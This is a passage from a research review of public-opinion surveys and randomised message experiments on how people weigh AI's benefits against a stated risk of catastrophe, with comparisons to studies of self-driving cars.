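Only one of these surveys asked people whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe in return for a stated benefit. The psychologist Michael Noetel and his colleagues at the University of Queensland ran it in 2025 with 933 Australians. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

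Under Bostrom's simplest rule, a risk of up to 33% would be acceptable for the 20 years alone. Half of these Australians set their limit below 1%, even with climate change solved as well. Anyone who refuses a 1% risk of catastrophe should also refuse a 5% risk for the same benefit, and everyone's death is at least as bad as any other catastrophe. So if people are consistent, at least half would turn down the 19-to-1 gamble, with its 5% risk of killing everyone, if it offered these rewards.

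Häggström predicted that the average person would refuse a 1% risk even for a lifespan of 1,000 years. Noetel's result makes that more believable but doesn't confirm it, because 20 years is a much smaller reward and Australians were about evenly split. It also doesn't show how low people's limits are. Some might accept 0.5%, while others would refuse any risk. Researchers could find out by offering each person a list of risks from one in a million to 10%, much as Tversky and Kahneman offered students a list of sure sums. They would have to choose the list carefully, because the college graduates' estimates fell so far when the format and examples changed.

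In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. These answers are harder to interpret because Noetel's account of the question mentions the delay but not any cures that people would miss during it. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, using Bostrom's figure of 62 million ordinary deaths a year. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, reducing its chance by 4.5 percentage points would save 369 million lives on average. On a simple count of deaths, the delay would lose more lives than it saved if AI could prevent all 620 million ordinary deaths, but fewer if AI could prevent only half of them, or 310 million.

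People might support the delay anyway, for the sake of future generations or because they doubt the cures. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of the sample about the deaths and comparing their support with that of the other half, who would answer with only the catastrophe in mind.

Noetel gives more prominence to another result, that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Respondents give up nothing by endorsing that standard, and few people would say they wanted AI to be more dangerous than flying. We therefore learn much less from it about which risks they would accept than we do from the question about 1%. Noetel uses the survey to argue for stronger regulation, and the answers support him on the direction of public opinion, since 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

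### How risk and benefit add up

Polls usually ask about AI as a whole. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, split it into 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving people's health to destroying humanity. Each of 1,100 German adults rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales. The scales covered whether the thing would happen, how risky it was for the person, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall, which the researchers call its value. Here are some of the average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to +100:

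| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | 20 | 5 | 31 | 24 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −29 | 65 | −26 | −43 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |

The researchers then fitted a formula to predict a statement's value from its risk and benefit. In the 2025 journal version, the best-fitting weights are −0.490 for risk and +0.672 for benefit. A statement that scores 10 points higher on risk therefore tends to score 4.9 points lower on value, and one that scores 10 points higher on benefit tends to score 6.7 points higher. The formula, which also includes two very small terms, predicts a value of about 20 for "improves our health" (actual value 24) and −41 for "destroys humanity" (actual value −43).

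Benefit therefore had more weight, and the two ratings together accounted for 96.5% of the variation in value between statements. That figure overstates how predictable individual people are, because it is based on averages, each from about 230 people, in which individual differences largely cancel out.

The formula is also a poor guide to how people would weigh a catastrophe. On average, participants thought it just as bad for AI to act as a judge as for it to destroy humanity, and they rated the judge as riskier. They can hardly have weighed the two against each other, since half of them finished the whole survey, including 75 ratings of AI and several personality tests, in less than ten minutes, and few would have seen both statements. Brauner and colleagues say their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments. Participants' ratings of likelihood had almost no relation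 to their ratings of value, so they seem to have judged how good or bad an outcome would be if it happened. To judge a gamble, they would also need to consider how likely the outcome is.

People also tended to rate the riskier statements about AI as less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.52. Brauner and colleagues attribute this to a bias that makes people play down the benefits of a technology they find risky. They could be right, but the ratings may simply be accurate, as with cigarettes and solar power. AI that watches people's private lives, for example, really is threatening and of little use to them. People who saw more risk in AI across all the statements also tended to see less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64, which could reflect what they know about AI as well as how they feel about it.

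These correlations can't show whether asking about benefits changes concern, because all 1,100 people rated both risk and benefits. Finding out would require a separate group that rated only the risk, as in Skagerlund and colleagues' study. Testing whether information about benefits changes concern requires random assignment, which some researchers have begun to use with messages about AI.

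## What experiments with AI messages have found

Unlike a comparison of polls, an experiment can isolate the effect of one change in wording, because researchers decide at random who reads which message. With enough people, the groups will be similar in age, politics and how worried they already were. If they then answer the same questions differently, the message is the likely reason.

There are three ways to use random assignment to study how benefits affect views of a catastrophe:

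- *Benefit instead of risk.* Some people read about the good AI might do and others about the harm.
- *Benefit added to risk.* Some people read about the harm alone and others about the harm and the benefit together.
- *Explicit gamble.* People say whether they would accept a stated chance of catastrophe for a stated benefit, and researchers vary the chance, the benefit or the wording.

An experiment would test the difference between the first pollster's question and the second's if it described a benefit alongside a risk or offered people an explicit gamble. Nearly all the experiments on AI that mention benefits describe them instead of the risks.

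### Benefits in place of risks

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online studies from 2024, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions. For each person, the five were all about AI catastrophe, all about present harms such as bias, or all about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

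The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, but this was not reliable after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result, but in the third they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

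Because of that aim, the article's text gives estimates for the headlines about catastrophe but not for those about benefits. Readers have to use the charts and public data to find out whether the headlines about benefits made people less concerned about catastrophe or present harms.

The ratings are also closer to estimates of what AI might do than to measures of concern. For the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and someone could think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

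An experiment funded by Georgia State University in May 2024 gives clearer figures for good news. Just over 3,000 Americans took part, in a sample matched to the census. One group of 829 read a mock news article of 426 words about how AI would improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. Another 877 read an equally long article about the harm AI could do in the same areas, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. These are the differences from the last group, all on seven-point scales:

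| Answer | After reading about benefits | After reading about risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No reliable change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No reliable change | +0.31 |

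*The figures in the second and third rows are identical in the published results.*

Bad news about AI changed people's views two to three times as much as good news did. Efendic and colleagues found a similar imbalance for other technologies. The imbalance may not be general, because the two articles might not have been equally persuasive, and many Americans already expect benefits from AI. The reported significance levels imply that good news affected whether people thought the benefits outweigh the risks with a *d* of about 0.14, compared with about 0.38 for bad news. Good news therefore had a much smaller effect than the average wording change in experiments on risky choices.

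These results don't show that reading about AI's benefits makes it seem safer. Someone who moves towards "benefits outweigh risks" may think the benefits are larger without thinking the risks are any smaller. Finucane and colleagues could tell the difference because their students rated risk and benefit separately. Readers of the article about risks also weren't weighing extinction against benefits, because the article covered errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots instead.

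The comparison with the control group also has a weakness. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The people left in the other two groups may therefore have been more careful readers to begin with than those in the control group.

An earlier experiment by Brewer, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Delaware tested much shorter messages in a nationally representative online survey. Some people read that AI could make them safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one and 58% among people who read neither.

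A benefit mentioned in a poll question is much more like that single sentence than a 426-word article, so adding "which could cure most disease" to the first pollster's question about concern might barely change the answers. But a cure for most disease is a more specific promise than solving many of the world's problems, and Brewer and Wilson asked participants about support for AI, not worry.

### Warnings with no benefit to weigh

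Other researchers have tested only warnings. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a set of articles. Most participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms, such as how models "think", while others made the same points in mechanical terms. The choice of terms had little or no effect on most answers.

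Another 97 people read published warnings about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if reading had changed people's views than if it hadn't. The answers about safety testing were 37 times more likely. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

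The evidence was inconclusive on whether the warnings made people more likely to agree that humans could lose control of AI. The surveys before and after reading used different statements about this, which could have hidden a change. Hou and colleagues also compared these 97 people only with their own earlier answers, so some of the shift may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

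The articles' topics seem to have mattered far more than how they described AI. That fits the distinction between adding a fact and restating one, but restating a risk has had its largest effects when the number format changes, and the experiment didn't vary that.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which warnings about AI would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set.

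Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. But people may also have rejected these messages because they thought extinction unlikely, and the test can't separate these explanations.

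The test measured mobilisation, not whether people would accept a gamble. A mother might find a message about her son's job prospects a better reason to sign a petition, yet still refuse the 19-to-1 gamble because it could kill him. The method also only ranks messages, so the one that comes last out of 18 could still make people more concerned than no message would.

The highest estimates of catastrophe in this research come from the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, whom Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was also the speaker and had co-written the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and then the audience asked questions.

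About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. Participants chose one of seven bands for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% if each band counts as its midpoint. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change looks larger in the median because the median can only move by whole bands. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 chose a higher band and 6 chose a lower one.

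People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

The survey had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from social pressure in a room where the speaker had just argued that AI is dangerous. The audience was also far from typical. Even before the talk, its median estimate was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares had added an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised the estimates. The lowest band was "under 5%", so someone who put the chance at 1 in 30 million had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 4%, and both counted as 2.5% in the average.

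### Warnings with reassurance added

A few researchers have combined a warning with something more comforting, though not with AI's benefits. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of several arguments for taking the risk seriously, and then estimated it again.

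In the first poll, a list of counterarguments appeared below each argument. The main poll, with 500 people, left them out.

| | Lowered their estimate | Kept it | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 53% | 30% | 18% |
| Without counterarguments (500 people) | 15% | 65% | 20% |

About the same share of people raised their estimate in both polls, but far more people lowered it when they saw counterarguments. The effect could be smaller than it looks, because AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to the two versions and the first poll was very small.

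The second estimates were also noisy. As a check, some people in the main poll read that AI might contribute substantially to music production, presented as a reason to fear for humanity. They rated this more compelling than most of the real arguments. People who answered by choosing from buttons, which included "less than 1%", also gave lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider, even before they had read anything.

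In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from the danger to those efforts. The fourth group read no article.

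The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Only 2% of people who read no article called the risk "extremely high", compared with 9% of those who read the frightening one. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no reliable difference between them.

Johanna warns that the work tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because it used only one article of each kind, some other feature of the text could also explain the differences. The results also provide little evidence about the 19-to-1 gamble, because news of safety efforts, unlike a promise of cures, is a good reason to think a catastrophe less likely.

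### Accepting a stated risk from cars

The closest studies to a randomised test of an explicit gamble are about self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, 2019) developed the method with 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent (*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*) then repeated it with 549 people in South Korea.

Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and other public places and randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving traffic. Each person said whether they would accept each of a series of yearly death rates, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1 in 10 million. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers to find the death rate that a given share of people would accept.

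Half of the Koreans surveyed accepted a death rate of 1 in 100,000 for human drivers, but only about 1 in 450,000 for self-driving cars. On average across different levels of acceptance, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. People tolerate more risk in practice than these answers suggest. The death rate on South Korean roads was about 1 in 12,000, eight times what half of the Koreans said they would accept from human drivers, yet most of them presumably still travelled by road.

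In another experiment, 273 Korean students imagined riding in a taxi with an average safety record, driven by either a person or a computer. On ten-point scales, the students with the self-driving taxi reported more fear (6.4 against 3.5) and slightly less acceptance of the risk (4.0 against 4.6). Lower trust statistically accounted for part of the difference in acceptance, but fear did not. Another 120 students, who read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, accepted its risk as readily as the earlier students had accepted the human driver's, but they were still more afraid of it than the earlier students had been of the human driver. People might similarly come to accept a risk from AI without becoming much less worried about it.

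In an expected-value calculation, someone who weighed deaths caused by AI five times as heavily as deaths from disease would need a benefit of 26, rather than 5.3, to take the 19-to-1 gamble. But preferring a human driver to a computer isn't the same as preferring disease to AI, and a car crash doesn't threaten humanity. Liu and colleagues also held the benefit constant without stating it, so we can't tell from their results how much more risk people would accept for a larger reward.

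### The experiments nobody has run

| Experiment | What people read or judged | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Benefit instead of risk |
| Georgia State University | An article about benefits or about risks | Benefit instead of risk |
| Brewer and Wilson | A hopeful or an alarming sentence | Benefit instead of risk |
| Hou and colleagues | Warnings or neutral explanations | Benefit instead of risk, but with no text about benefits |
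| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages about six kinds of harm | Benefit instead of risk, but with other harms as the alternative |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk followed by counterarguments | Benefit added to risk, but with no benefits and no control group |
| AI Impacts | Arguments with or without counterarguments | Benefit added to risk, but with counterarguments instead |
| Johanna | Warnings with or without news of safety efforts | Benefit added to risk, but with safety efforts instead |
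| Liu and colleagues | Stated death rates for two kinds of car | Explicit gamble, but about traffic |

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised test of adding a benefit to a message about AI catastrophe, or of varying the terms of an explicit gamble on one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports an experiment with AI experts, but it tested neither, since participants read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral article. Noetel asked Australians about only one offer, with a 1% risk, so the results can't show how a different chance, benefit or wording would have changed the answer.

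*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a format that would suit the gamble, in which participants choose between two proposals for regulating AI. The experiment randomly varies whether each proposal aims to protect people from AI's harms or to promote innovation, and whether it applies nationally or internationally. A version that instead offered AI programmes with randomly chosen extinction risks and cures would measure how much extra risk people accept for each extra benefit. Because people compare options side by side in this format, a separate group would have to judge one programme at a time.

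Any such study would have to be large. If adding a benefit changed answers by a *d* of 0.14, as good news did in the Georgia State experiment, researchers would need more than 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.
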